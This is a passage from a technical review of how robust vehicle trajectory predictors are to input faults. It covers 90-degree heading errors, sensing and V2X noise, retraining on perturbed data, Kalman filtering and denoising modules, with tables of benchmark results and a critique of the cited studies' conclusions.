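These figures are for a predictor that always continues forward. In the rotated input, only the heading is wrong, and the past positions and the map are still correctly aligned with each other. A predictor that continued the past motion or followed the lane would therefore output a path to the right. Converting that path back with the same wrong heading would rotate it to the correct direction, so the two errors would cancel out.

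A vehicle can also use the history to correct the heading before the conversion. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) describes such a step for lidar units mounted at junctions. It shifts the measured heading towards the direction of travel, and does so more strongly at higher speeds. By default, it treats the direction of travel as reliable from 0.75 m/s. This should catch a 90-degree error on a moving car. It can't help with a cyclist whom the vehicle has only just detected, because a single position has no direction of travel, and it could make the heading estimate worse for a reversing car. A car waiting at a junction has no recent movement to check its heading against, even though that heading may be the best clue to which way it will go.

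### The 90-degree test

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues added the 90 degrees only to the target's last heading, so the earlier headings in the history stayed correct.

| Model | minADE, clean | minADE, heading wrong by 90° | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 8.83 m | 8.83 m | 0% |
| LSTM | 5.16 m | 23.45 m | 354.5% |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 m | 18.74 m | 1,248.2% |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 m | 20.70 m | 1,444.8% |

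The other faults in the benchmark had much smaller effects. The largest increase was 111% without the map and 185% with a single observation. This fault also made all three neural networks much less accurate than the constant-velocity predictor, which removing the map had not done.

The constant-velocity model is unaffected because it uses the target's velocity, stored as one component per map axis, which the perturbation does not change. A real tracker that estimated heading and velocity from the same inaccurate bounding boxes could get both wrong, and the model's predictions would then get worse too.

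The LSTM also received this correct velocity, and all three networks received the past positions, so in principle each had enough information to determine the direction of travel. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues attribute the failure to the training. The heading was always correct there, so the networks had little opportunity to learn to check whether the target was really moving forward. This explanation is convincing because retraining with the same heading error removed most of the performance loss.

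Slow targets and multiple predictions may explain why the errors of 19 to 23 m are well below the 57 m in the table of angles, so the lower errors don't show that the models corrected most of the rotation. Many targets drive more slowly than 10 m/s or stand still, and the formula gives about 21 m for a target moving at 3.6 m/s. MotionCNN and MultiPath++ also produced several candidate trajectories. The true path in the rotated scene leads off to the right, so a candidate that turns right or hardly moves can be closer to it than the one that drives straight on.

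A tester could measure the correction directly by dividing the model's actual error for each target by the error that the formula gives for that target's true path. For a model with one output, a ratio near 1 would mean that the model had followed the wrong heading completely, and a ratio near 0 would mean that it had ignored that heading. Limiting the comparison to targets that moved a minimum distance, such as 20 m, would exclude parked cars.

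### Other choices of frame

The agent-centred frame is still common. *Branch-JEPA* (2026) places the origin at the target's last observed position and rotates the scene by its last observed heading. *DeMo++* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also describes an agent-centred system.

The main alternative is one frame for the whole scene, centred on a single road user or on the automated car. In the car's own frame, a wrong heading for the cyclist would change only the numbers that describe her heading, while the lanes and the other road users would stay in place. *FutureNet-LOF* (2024) compares the two approaches on computing time and accuracy. A shared frame saves time because the network encodes the scene once instead of once per target, but it can make predictions less accurate for road users away from the centre. Robustness to heading errors may be another reason to use one, provided that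 the car's estimate of its own heading is accurate. An error in that estimate rotates every target in the scene by the same angle.

A predictor can also divide the track into short segments and give each its own coordinate frame. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) converts each segment using the position and heading at its end. One wrong heading in the middle of the history would then distort only a segment or two. But the last heading is still critical, because it sets the frame in which the network looks up nearby lanes and road users for its first prediction step.

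### Sensing noise and V2X noise

A fixed 90-degree error represents a gross failure. In their two 2026 papers, Salehi and colleagues study smaller random errors that affect every observation, with sensing noise for objects the car's own sensors detect and V2X noise for the rest.

Sensing noise affects an object's position, speed and heading. Its standard deviation is 0.001 times the distance, and is expressed in metres for position, metres per second for speed and radians for heading.

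An object hidden behind another is never detected. The later paper uses limits of 90 and 140 m, so a car in plain view at 115 m has a (140 − 115)/50 = 50% chance of detection.

| Standard deviation at 115 m | Detected by the car's sensors | Reported through V2X |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.115 m | up to 2 m |
| Speed | 0.115 m/s | 0 |
| Heading | 0.115 rad, or 6.6° | 0 |

The V2X column is based on the written description, which gives only a position error. Under this model, heading error is several degrees for cars the vehicle can see and zero for cars it can't. V2X noise therefore shifts the agent-centred frame without rotating it, while sensing noise mainly rotates it.

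The rotation is Gaussian, so its average size is about 0.8σ, or 5.3 degrees here. A predictor that simply continued forward at 10 m/s would then be off by 2.8 m on average over the six seconds that Argoverse 2 requires. With V2X noise of σ = 2 m in each coordinate, the last reported position is on average 2.5 m from the true one, and a predictor that used it uncorrected would shift its whole prediction by that distance. At long range, the two kinds of noise could cause similar errors in a predictor that doesn't correct for them.

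If the software repeats the random draw for every frame, the same car at 115 m also switches between its two sources. About half of its positions would be accurate to roughly a decimetre, and the rest would be scattered over several metres. A real vehicle would normally combine the two sources, and its sensors would tend to keep or lose an object for several frames at a time.

### DeMo++ under noise

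In their later paper, Salehi and colleagues test DeMo++ on Argoverse 2 with these two kinds of noise. All rows except the first include sensing noise.

| V2X noise (σ) | minADE, best of six | minFDE, best of six | minADE, most confident | minFDE, most confident | Miss rate, most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.61 m | 1.12 m | 1.50 m | 3.70 m | 55% |
| 0 m | 0.86 m | 1.39 m | 1.77 m | 4.20 m | 60% |
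| 0.5 m | 1.33 m | 1.88 m | 2.64 m | 5.50 m | 67% |
| 1.0 m | 1.82 m | 2.52 m | 3.54 m | 6.90 m | 69% |
| 2.0 m | 2.46 m | 3.40 m | 4.79 m | 9.03 m | 71% |

The last column is the least informative because it counts an error of 2.1 m the same as one of 9 m. Raising the V2X noise from 0.5 to 2.0 m added only four percentage points to the miss rate of the most confident candidate, although its end point moved another 3.5 m from the truth. The loss is clearer in the hit rate, which fell from 45% to 29% of targets, so more than a third of the predictions that used to end within 2 m no longer did.

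At the highest noise level, minADE for the best of six rose by 1.85 m to 4.0 times its clean value, and minFDE rose by 2.28 m to 3.0 times its clean value. Salehi and colleagues conclude from such differences that noise affects the shape of a predicted trajectory more than its end point. The results don't really support this, because the end-point error grew more in metres, and the factor for minADE is larger because its clean value is smaller. Shifting a perfectly shaped trajectory sideways by 2 m can produce the same pattern.

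### Does the confidence ranking fail?

In the later paper's example scene, the candidate with the highest confidence was no longer the best of the six under strong noise. Salehi and colleagues infer that noise also damages the model's ability to rank its candidates. In the earlier paper, they report that the candidate with the highest confidence in high-noise scenes is often the least accurate.

The averages are less clear. On clean data, the most confident candidate already had 2.5 times the error of the best one. At 2 m of V2X noise, this factor fell to 1.9, although the gap grew from 0.89 to 2.33 m. The smaller factor doesn't show that the ranking got worse, but it doesn't prove that the ranking held up either, because a shift common to all six candidates makes their errors more alike.

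Counting how often the most confident candidate is also the most accurate would be easy. If that share fell towards the one in six expected from random ranking as the noise increased, the claim would hold for the dataset and not just for the plotted scenes. The probabilities matter for planning because a car can respond to six poor candidates with well-calibrated probabilities, for example by slowing down, but has no reason to do so when the wrong path is given a high probability.

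### How much of the history the car's sensors covered

Salehi and colleagues also sorted the targets by visibility, the share of the history in which the car's own sensors detected the target. With V2X noise at 2 m, errors rose sharply for targets with less than 10% visibility, whose histories consist almost entirely of V2X reports.

Even for targets with above 90% visibility, minADE was about 52% higher than on clean data, minFDE 37% higher and the miss rate 58% higher. Salehi and colleagues take this as a sign that a few noisy V2X positions are enough to make predictions substantially worse. That is possible, especially if one of them is the last position, because an error there moves the origin of the whole scene. However, these targets also had sensing noise in nearly every frame. Sensing noise alone raised the average minADE over all targets by 41%, so it could account for most of the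 52% increase. Scoring the same group of targets with the V2X noise set to zero would show how much that noise contributes.

### Five models compared

The later paper repeats the test with four more predictors, all trained on clean Argoverse 2 data. At worst, the error rose to about six times its value on clean data.

| Model | Rank on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard | Result under strong V2X noise |
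|---|---|---|
| DeMo | 6 | Candidates stay close together, roughly in the true direction |
| DeMo++ | 8 | minFDE below 4 m, and the most robust overall because of its low miss rate |
| QCNet | 13 | minFDE below 4 m, but candidates spread widely and some leave the road |
| Forecast-MAE | 80 | Largest minADE and minFDE of the five |
| SIMPL | 134 | minFDE of up to 5 m, with widely spread candidates |

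The descriptions of how the candidates spread come from one plotted scene per model. Salehi and colleagues observe that lower-ranked models were more sensitive to noise. This holds between the two groups but not within them, since Forecast-MAE ranks well above SIMPL and did worse. Five models are too few to establish a trend, though the models with the best clean scores were not unusually sensitive to noise.

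The result for Forecast-MAE is surprising at first, because the network was pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of the trajectories and the map. However, the parts left visible during pretraining were always accurate, so the network was not trained to discount incorrect input.

### Is sensing noise really harmless?

Salehi and colleagues call all five models "relatively robust" to sensing noise, which is fair in comparison with V2X noise. Sensing noise caused only 0.25 m of the 1.85 m total increase in DeMo++'s minADE.

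The error still rose by 41%, from 0.61 to 0.86 m. In the results that Zhang, Song and colleagues list for the Argoverse 2 test data, an error of 0.86 m would put DeMo++ among the three least accurate of the fifteen models, between HDGT (0.84 m) and THOMAS (0.88 m). Those models had clean input, so the comparison isn't fair to DeMo++, but it shows that an increase of 0.25 m is about as large as the improvement made over several years. The other metrics rose less, with minFDE up by 24% and the most confident candidate's minADE by 18%. Targets outside the range of the car's sensors apparently had no noise in this row, so the error for the other targets probably rose by more than the average.

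Part of the 41% may come from a difference in test scenes rather than from the noise. Salehi and colleagues' clean scores match, to two decimals, the scores that Zhang and colleagues published for the official test split. In the earlier paper, all the clean values end in a zero, such as 0.610 m, while the noisy ones have three full decimals, such as 0.947 m. This suggests that the clean values came from published results. Neither paper says which split the noisy tests used. If it was the validation split, the clean and noisy scores come from different scenes. The comparison between 0.86 m and 2.46 m doesn't have this problem, since both values come from the noisy tests.

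The claim also depends on how large the sensing noise is. Salehi and colleagues took their formula from Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, who applied it to position and speed, but not to heading. There it is the milder of two models. The harsher one uses a position error of

σ = 0.01 + d/20

At 115 m, this gives an error of 5.8 m, which is fifty times the error in the mild model and more than the strongest V2X noise in either of Salehi and colleagues' papers. Beyond 40 m, the error exceeds the 2 m of V2X noise in the main tests.

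With the harsher model, the order is reversed, and sensing noise matters more than positioning error. Mohammadisarab and colleagues simulated a motorway on which half of the vehicles shared their detections, and measured the share of vehicles that the receiving car located to within 5 m. Strong sensing noise reduced this share from about 98% to 75%. Adding satellite positioning errors with a standard deviation of 2 m reduced it by only about another 3%. The harsher model's values describe raw measurements, which a tracker would smooth before they reached a predictor, so adding noise of this size directly to the tracks would be too severe. Still, robustness to the mild model is little evidence that a predictor would cope with lidar data collected in heavy rain.

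### Errors that drift

Salehi and colleagues add an independent random error at every time step. This is a common simplification. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, assumes that errors in a car's own position are independent over time.

*Optimizations for Hardware-in-the-Loop-Based V2X Validation Platforms* (Mafakheri, Gonnella and colleagues, 2021) reports the error in the satellite position of a car parked in Bologna. The error had a root mean square of 2.32 m and peaks of more than 5 m, and it changed slowly, with a correlation time of about 10 seconds. It was measured from the long-term average position, so these figures exclude any constant offset.

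To simulate such errors, Mafakheri and colleagues calculate each one partly from the last. With T as the time between two positions in seconds:

new error = e^(−T/10) · last error + √(1 − e^(−2T/10)) · fresh random error

They apply this to the size and angle of the error. Applying it to each coordinate instead, with σ = 2 m, simplifies the comparison with independent noise. At ten positions per second, each error includes 99% of the previous one.

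| Standard deviation in one coordinate, σ = 2 m | Independent errors | Drifting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Change from one frame to the next | 2.8 m | 0.28 m |
| Apparent speed of a parked car between frames | 28 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| Error left after averaging 5 s of positions of a parked car | 0.28 m | 1.85 m |

A model trained on clean tracks has had no examples of a car that jumps almost 3 m every tenth of a second, so independent noise may cause larger errors than a real positioning fault of the same size. DeMo++'s 2.46 m would then be too pessimistic. However, averaging removes most of the independent noise but very little of the drift, so Salehi and colleagues tested their two remedies, a Kalman filter and retraining on noisy data, on an easier problem than real driving would present.

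A drifting error can also be harder to notice. If a car's reported position is 2 m too far left for the whole five seconds, its track looks normal and may run along the edge of the next lane. The nearest lane on the map may then be the wrong one, which could mislead the predictor.

Errors in onboard sensors have similar patterns. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reviews models that learn to estimate a sensor's error from its error at the previous moment.

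Errors can also be correlated between objects. *The Impact of Road Configuration in V2V-based Cooperative Localization* (2017) describes the biases in nearby vehicles' satellite positions as highly correlated. When a single sender reports several objects, the error in its own position shifts all of them equally, so the gaps between them stay correct. If the tester draws a separate error for each object with σ = 2 m, the error in the gap between two cars in a queue has a standard deviation of 2.8 m, and the cars may overlap. This could matter a great deal for predictors that model interactions, which all five tested predictors do.

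Running the released DeMo++ model on drifting errors, with one error per sender and the same σ, would need no new training. Comparing the result with 2.46 m would show how much of the measured damage comes from the size of the errors and how much from their jumping.

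## Retraining on perturbed data

A network trained on clean data has not encountered missing maps, single-frame tracks or badly wrong headings. The obvious remedy is to add these faults to the training data. A tester who has already written the perturbations can apply them to the training scenes too, and the scenes need no new labels because the recorded futures stay correct.

### One new network for each fault

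Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues made three new training sets, one for each fault. Each set contained all the original data plus a copy in which every target had that fault. They trained a new version of each network on each set and scored it on clean data and on test data with the same fault. The LSTM doesn't use a map, so the missing-map fault didn't apply to it and it needed only two new versions, which made eight retrained networks in all.

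Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues made several choices in this procedure without comparing the alternatives. Half of the training examples contained a fault, presumably a far higher share than a usable car would encounter. A share of 10% might protect the network almost as well and interfere less with what it learns from clean data, or it might be too small. They left the share of perturbed data to future work.

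The severity was also the same in every perturbed example, with each wrong heading off by exactly 90 degrees in the same direction. For a moving target, the network therefore had to distinguish only two cases, which is much easier than estimating an unknown angle. If the past positions lie behind the target, the heading is right and the path continues forward. If they lie to its left, the heading is wrong and the path continues to the right.

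A small experiment in *Multi-Transmotion* (2024), on predicting how people move, suggests that variety in training can matter a lot. It compares a model trained with a fixed number of input parts hidden and one trained with a random selection hidden. With all types of input available, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.96 respectively. With only trajectories, and no body poses or bounding boxes, the error was a third lower with random hiding, at 1.00 compared with 1.50.

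Each network in the 2023 benchmark was also trained on only one type of fault. A car would need either one network that handles all three or a reliable way to pick the right network for the fault at hand. Software can detect a missing map or a short track, but not a wrong heading. When the cyclist comes out from behind the van, the predictor may have only one observation of her, with a poor heading. None of the three training sets contained that combination.

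### How much of the lost accuracy came back

A simple way to compare the results is to calculate the share of the original loss that retraining removed:

share recovered = (perturbed minADE before retraining − perturbed minADE after) / (perturbed minADE before retraining − original clean minADE)

At 0%, retraining has made no difference. At 100%, the retrained network is as accurate with the fault as the original network was without it. For MotionCNN without a map, the error was 2.93 m before retraining and 1.59 m after, and the original clean error was 1.39 m:

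(2.93 − 1.59) / (2.93 − 1.39) = 1.34 / 1.54 ≈ 87%

The same calculation for all eight networks gives a very uneven picture.

| Fault | Model | minADE under the fault, before | minADE under the fault, after | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | MotionCNN | 2.93 m | 1.59 m | 87% |
| No map | MultiPath++ | 2.30 m | 1.81 m | 51% |
| One observation | LSTM | 9.44 m | 9.37 m | 2% |
| One observation | MotionCNN | 3.96 m | 1.75 m | 86% |
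| One observation | MultiPath++ | 2.49 m | 2.40 m | 8% |
| Wrong heading | LSTM | 23.45 m | 6.30 m | 94% |
| Wrong heading | MotionCNN | 18.74 m | 1.46 m | 100% |
| Wrong heading | MultiPath++ | 20.70 m | 1.31 m | 100% |

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues report the error increase that remains after retraining as a percentage of the retrained network's own clean error, which can overstate the benefit of retraining. For MultiPath++ without a map, that percentage fell by more than three quarters, from 72% to 16%, partly because the clean error rose from 1.34 to 1.56 m. Compared with the original clean error, the retrained network's error is still 35% higher when the map is missing.

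With a single observation, by contrast, MultiPath++'s percentage rose slightly, from 85.8% to 87.5%, even though its error under the fault fell. This is again because the denominator, its clean error, had fallen to 1.28 m.

The abstract reports error increases of up to 1,444.8% before retraining and up to 87.5% after, but these figures are not directly comparable because the first is for a wrong heading and the second is for a late detection. For late detection alone, the largest increase fell from 184.9% before retraining to 87.5% after.

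### Lost information or unfamiliar input

A fault can harm a prediction by removing information or by producing an input unlike the training data. Retraining can fix only the second problem, so it gives a rough way to separate the two. Any error that disappears after retraining must have come from unfamiliar input or from poor original training. The error that remains is an upper limit on the effect of the lost information, because a better-trained network might reduce it further.

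The wrong heading removed almost no information that the networks needed, since the past positions still showed the direction of travel. Even so, the LSTM's score was 1.14 m worse than its original score on clean data. It recovered slightly less than the other two networks, possibly because it has no map. When a car is waiting at a junction, the other two can compare its heading with the direction of the lane, but the LSTM has nothing to check it against.

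The retrained MultiPath++ was slightly more accurate with the wrong heading (1.31 m) than with the right one (1.33 m). This difference is about what one would expect from a network that has learned to treat the two inputs as equivalent, so it is no reason to think that a wrong heading helps.

Without the map, the retrained MotionCNN was only 0.20 m worse than the original model was on clean data. MultiPath++ was 0.47 m worse than its original clean score, even though it also receives the history and the traffic.

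Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues conclude that retraining helps unless past observations are the only extra information a model can use. The LSTM's late-detection results fit this conclusion, but MultiPath++ recovered only 8% even though it still had the map and the traffic.

After retraining, MotionCNN's error with one observation was 1.75 m, against 2.40 m for MultiPath++. But MultiPath++ should have had more information, because it receives the target's current speed, which MotionCNN's images don't show. So at least 0.65 m of MultiPath++'s error can't be due to lost information.

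Konev's version of MultiPath++ randomly hides time steps, which may have limited the benefit of retraining. If the benchmark kept this feature, which the paper doesn't specify, the original network had already been trained on data with gaps, so retraining had less to add. That could explain the small share recovered, but not the 2.40 m result after retraining. With single observations making up half of the retraining data, MultiPath++ should have done at least as well as MotionCNN.

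The way the two networks learn may be more important. Both treat each predicted position as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, and training rewards them for giving a high probability to the true path. In MotionCNN, Konev and colleagues fixed the width of that distribution. In Konev's version of MultiPath++, the network predicts the width itself. If a candidate misses the true position by d and the width is s, the penalty for that position is, apart from a constant,

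d² / (2s²) + 2·ln s

For a 10 m miss, the penalty is 50 when the width is fixed at 1 m. If the network can widen the distribution to about 7 m, the penalty drops to 4.9 without the candidate moving.

So when information is missing, MotionCNN can reduce its penalty only by placing its six candidates better, for instance by spreading them over several possible speeds. Better placement also improves minADE. MultiPath++ can also reduce its penalty by predicting a larger uncertainty, which doesn't affect minADE. This would fit the pattern in the table, where MotionCNN ends up ahead for the two faults that remove information, and MultiPath++ ends up ahead for the wrong heading, which removes none. This explanation is a guess, since Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues don't describe the penalties they used. Retraining MultiPath++ with a fixed width would test it.

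The late-detection version of MultiPath++ has the best clean score in the benchmark, so it must have learned a great deal from the clean half of its training data. It learned almost nothing useful from the perturbed half. A programming mistake that made the perturbed training data differ from the perturbed test data could also explain this. Nothing in the paper points to such a mistake, but scoring the network on its own perturbed training examples would be a quick way to rule it out.

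### The effect on clean data

A car will mostly receive usable input, so retraining is less attractive if it makes ordinary predictions worse. Hagenus and colleagues found in their survey that training on perturbed data tends to reduce accuracy on clean data, and that mixing in clean examples can limit the reduction. They count the 2023 benchmark among the evidence for the reduction, but four of its eight retrained networks did better on clean data and the other four did worse.

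| Model | Original | Retrained without maps | Retrained on one observation | Retrained on wrong headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.16 m | – | 5.17 m (+0.2%) | 5.39 m (+4.5%) |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 m | 1.35 m (−2.9%) | 1.34 m (−3.6%) | 1.45 m (+4.3%) |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 m | 1.56 m (+16.4%) | 1.28 m (−4.5%) | 1.33 m (−0.7%) |

The improvements are plausible because a network that can't rely on every input has a harder time memorising individual scenes. Konev had noticed such memorisation especially with the rarer types of road user. In *RMP*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied a related idea before the main training by hiding positions at random time steps and training a network to fill them in. This made its later predictions more accurate, particularly for road users who had been out of view for a while.

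The retrained networks may also have improved simply because they trained for longer. Each new training set was twice the size of the original, so if the number of passes through the data stayed the same, the retrained networks had twice as many updates. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues don't say how long they trained the networks. They also didn't train a network on two copies of the clean data, which would have separated the effect of the perturbation from that of the extra updates.

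Wrong headings could harm clean predictions because a network learns to give the heading less weight when half of the headings in training are wrong. This makes little difference for a moving car but could matter for a stationary one. The LSTM and MotionCNN got about 4% worse, but MultiPath++ didn't, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

Chance may account for several of these changes, because each score comes from one training run. MotionCNN's four clean scores lie between 1.34 and 1.45 m, a range that variation between runs might produce. The 16.4% increase for MultiPath++ is harder to attribute to chance, since the other three versions lie within 0.06 m of one another. The network may have learned to rely less on the map even when it had one, although MotionCNN improved slightly after the same treatment. Training that version of MultiPath++ two more times would show whether the increase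 is real.

Whether such a cost is worth paying depends on how often the fault occurs. Retraining MultiPath++ without maps adds 0.22 m to the error when the map is there and saves 0.49 m when it isn't. The average error is the same with and without retraining when the map is missing in

0.22 / (0.22 + 0.49) ≈ 31%

of predictions. If the map is missing less often than that, the original network has the lower average error. The car could avoid the trade-off by storing both networks and switching when the map disappears, which would give 1.34 m with a map and 1.81 m without.

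Retraining MotionCNN on wrong headings raises its average error by 0.06 m on clean data and lowers it by 17.28 m when headings are wrong by 90 degrees. Retraining therefore reduces the overall average error even if only one heading in 290 is wrong by that much. A safety engineer would probably accept a larger increase in clean-data error than these averages suggest, because an error of 19 m can cause a crash, while an extra 6 cm almost certainly won't.

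### Retraining against filtering the input

A developer can try to remove the noise first instead of training the network to cope with it. Salehi and colleagues compared the two approaches on DeMo++, the least noise-sensitive of their five predictors, and Forecast-MAE, the most sensitive.

The retraining added sensing noise and V2X noise to the target histories in Argoverse 2, with the standard deviation of the V2X noise drawn at random between 0.1 and 2.0 m. The networks, loss functions and training settings stayed the same. Unlike the 2023 procedure, the retraining varied the severity of the noise, and it seems to have replaced the clean histories with noisy ones instead of adding the noisy ones as a second copy.

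For the filtering, they used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from inaccurate measurements. At each time step, the filter moves its last estimate forward at constant velocity, then shifts it part of the way towards the new measurement. How far it shifts depends on two settings, the assumed error of the measurements and the assumed error of the constant-velocity step.

With 2 m of V2X noise, the filter reduced DeMo++'s error from 4.0 to about 2.5 times its clean value, but Forecast-MAE's error was still about 4 times its clean value. Both retrained networks stayed within about 1.2 times their clean error on all three metrics. For DeMo++, this is a minADE of at most about 0.73 m, compared with 2.46 m for the original network without the filter. By the measure used for the 2023 results, retraining recovered more than 90% of the lost accuracy.

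Most of the original loss must have come from unfamiliar input, as with the wrong heading. The V2X errors are independent and leave the speed correct, so a network can learn to average most of them out, even for a moving car. Retraining would presumably recover much less of the loss if the errors drifted slowly.

The filter had a handicap too. Its settings assumed a position error of 0.30 m throughout, even when the actual error was 2 m. With those settings, the filter shifts its estimate roughly 52% of the way towards each new position. If the speed is accurate and the car really does drive at constant velocity, a filter with weight K leaves a position error of

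σ · √(K / (2 − K))

For K = 0.52 and σ = 2 m, the remaining error is about 1.2 m. A filter tuned for errors of 2 m would use a weight of only about 11% and reduce the remaining error to about 0.5 m.

Salehi and colleagues tried several configurations, but they used one setting for every noise level. In a car, the software has a record of where each position came from, so it could assume an error of 0.1 m for an object its own sensors detect and 2 m for one that another vehicle reports. The filter also cleaned only the target's track. If the neighbours' tracks were noisy too, as they were in the earlier tests, that noise remained.

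A better filter would probably narrow the gap but not close it. Even with V2X noise of only 0.1 m, the original DeMo++ had an error of 0.95 m, which is 1.6 times its clean error and well above the retrained network's error with 2 m of noise. Without retraining, the network seems to need an almost perfect track, which a real-time filter can't supply. Salehi and colleagues don't report results for a network retrained on filtered tracks. Every score in their comparison includes at least sensing noise, so they also don't show how retraining affects accuracy on clean data.

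### Predictors designed for noisy tracks

Because retraining worked, Salehi and colleagues question whether denoising modules and special architectures are still necessary. One of their two examples is NATRA, which they didn't test. In the experiments reported in *NATRA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), all the competing predictors had also trained on noisy data, so any advantage for NATRA is in addition to the benefit of retraining.

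NATRA adds a small network that takes a noisy history and outputs a cleaned one, which then goes to an ordinary predictor. The training uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It pushes the cleaned history to reveal as much as possible about the true future and as little as possible about the noisy history it came from:

minimise α · I(noisy history; cleaned history) − I(cleaned history; true future)

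Here, I is the mutual information, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Random sensor noise contains no information about where a pedestrian will go next, so the network can discard it without harming the second term.

Removing noise from the recorded track can also remove useful information. Li and colleagues therefore hide some of the positions and train the network to reconstruct them, which keeps the cleaned track close to the shape of the recorded one. A third part of the training compares predictions from the cleaned and noisy histories, and adds a penalty whenever the prediction from the cleaned history isn't more accurate by a set margin.

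NATRA was tested with HiVT on Argoverse 1 and compared with two simple ways to smooth a track. One is a moving average that gives the latest positions the most weight, and the other is a wavelet filter that removes rapid fluctuations.

| Method, all trained on noisy data | minADE, one path | minADE, best of six | minFDE, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 3.16 m | 0.93 m | 1.48 m |
| HiVT with moving average | 3.07 m | 0.91 m | 1.47 m |
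| HiVT with wavelet filter | 3.09 m | 0.90 m | 1.42 m |
| HiVT with NATRA | 2.78 m | 0.87 m | 1.37 m |

NATRA reduced the best-of-six error by about 6% and the single-path error by 12%. The wavelet filter gave half the best-of-six improvement and didn't require training an extra network. Li and colleagues don't report HiVT's scores on clean data alongside these results, so the share of lost accuracy that the methods recovered is unknown.

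The strength of the noise is also unclear, because they give it as σ = 4 with no unit. If this meant 4 m in each coordinate, even a straight line fitted to all 20 past positions would leave an error of about 1.7 m in each coordinate of the current position. An average error of 0.93 m over the whole future path would then be surprisingly low, so the noise was probably weaker than that.

The gains were larger for pedestrians. On the ETH/UCY recordings, with noise of σ = 0.4, NATRA reduced the error of the predictors GraphTern from 0.51 to 0.40 m and EqMotion from 0.42 to 0.35 m. These predictors receive only eight past positions, so they can average out much less of the noise than a network that receives 50. This leaves more noise for a denoising module to remove, and the difference in input length may explain why retraining alone looks so good on Argoverse 2.

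Li and colleagues also added the parts of NATRA to GraphTern one at a time. The mutual-information terms reduced the error from 0.51 to 0.47 m, reconstructing hidden positions reduced it to 0.42 m, and comparing the two predictions reduced it to 0.40 m. The largest reduction came from hiding and reconstructing positions, the same basic idea that Yang and colleagues used. Adding the parts in another order might have changed the size of each reduction.

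NATRA's advantage also held for other types of artificial noise and on a subset of the real recordings, where GraphTern's error fell from 0.48 to 0.42 m. Li and colleagues chose this subset to find naturally noisy tracks, fitting a smooth curve to each history and keeping the 10% with the worst fit. The track of a pedestrian who suddenly stops or turns round will also fit badly, so the subset may contain unusual movements as well as noisy measurements.

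These results don't support dropping denoising altogether, but they suggest training on noisy data first, since that needs no change to the predictor and adds no computing time in the car. The next step is to put a simple filter in front of the retrained network. A module like NATRA needs more computation, so it has to outperform that combination to be worth using. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins et al., 2026) instead proposes leaving the noise in the track and giving the predictor the tracker's own estimate of its uncertainty.

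## Perturbations that were absent from training

Retraining protects a network against many of the faults in its training data. On the road, the cyclist's track may contain a fault that the developers did not anticipate. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues argue that retraining gives no guarantee in that case, because unfamiliar input can make the network's predictions erratic again. A guarantee would require developers to identify every possible complication in advance, which is probably unfeasible.

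This is plausible, but the 2023 benchmark doesn't test it. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues scored each retrained network only on clean data and on its own fault. For MotionCNN, this leaves six gaps (minADE in metres):

| Trained on | Clean test | No map | One observation | Wrong heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 1.39 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 18.74 |
| Clean data and no map | 1.35 | 1.59 | ? | ? |
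| Clean data and one observation | 1.34 | ? | 1.75 | ? |
| Clean data and wrong heading | 1.45 | ? | ? | 1.46 |

The top row shows how much an unfamiliar fault can harm a network trained only on clean data, but not whether training on one fault helps or harms performance under another. MultiPath++ has the same six gaps and the LSTM has two, so 14 test runs would fill every gap without further training.

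After training without maps, MotionCNN presumably relied more on the target's history, so it might do worse than the original network when that history is missing. But it may also have learned to make better use of whatever input remains, in which case it would do better.

### Stronger noise of the same kind

Salehi and colleagues tested two retrained networks outside their training conditions, but only with stronger noise of the same kind. They trained DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE on V2X noise with a standard deviation of up to 2 m and tested them at up to 5 m. Errors stayed below about 1.5 times their clean values, compared with about 1.2 times within the trained range. The original networks with a Kalman filter did much worse at 5 m, with errors of up to about 3 times the clean value for DeMo++ and 8 times for Forecast-MAE.

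This result is good evidence that retraining can protect against stronger noise than the training data contained. It is only weak evidence about other faults, because the calculation that averages out independent errors works the same way at 5 m as at 2 m. If all 50 positions come from V2X messages, averaging reduces an error of 5 m in each coordinate to 5/√50 ≈ 0.71 m.

This calculation could fail for a different fault of the same size. Salehi and colleagues assume ideal V2X communication, with no lost or late messages. If every message instead arrived a quarter of a second late and the software didn't correct for the delay, a car driving at 10 m/s would appear 2.5 m behind its true position in every frame. Random noise with σ = 2 m also shifts each position by about 2.5 m on average, but averaging can't reduce the delay error because that error is always in the same direction.

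A missing map or a lost track differs even more from the training noise. Without a map, the network has to infer the lane from other inputs, and averaging positions doesn't help much with that. Averaging is also impossible if a track consists of a single V2X report.

### Two orientations or any angle

Training on one severity of a fault may not protect against other severities of the same fault. Every wrong heading in the 2023 training data had the same 90-degree error, so a network may have learned to recognise only two orientations.

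Testing other angles would reveal whether the network always corrects the heading by either 0 or 90 degrees, whichever fits the past positions better. If so, the remaining heading error is the difference between the actual error and the nearer of those two angles. For a car driving straight at 10 m/s, the average position error over eight seconds is then 81·sin(remaining error/2) metres.

| Heading error in the test | Remaining error | Average error, two orientations | Average error, any angle |
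|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0 m | 0 m |
| 10° | 10° | 7.1 m | 0 m |
| 45° | 45° | 31.0 m | 0 m |
| 80° | 10° | 7.1 m | 0 m |
| 90° | 0° | 0 m | 0 m |
| 180° | 90° | 57.3 m | 0 m |
| −90° | 90° | 57.3 m | 0 m |

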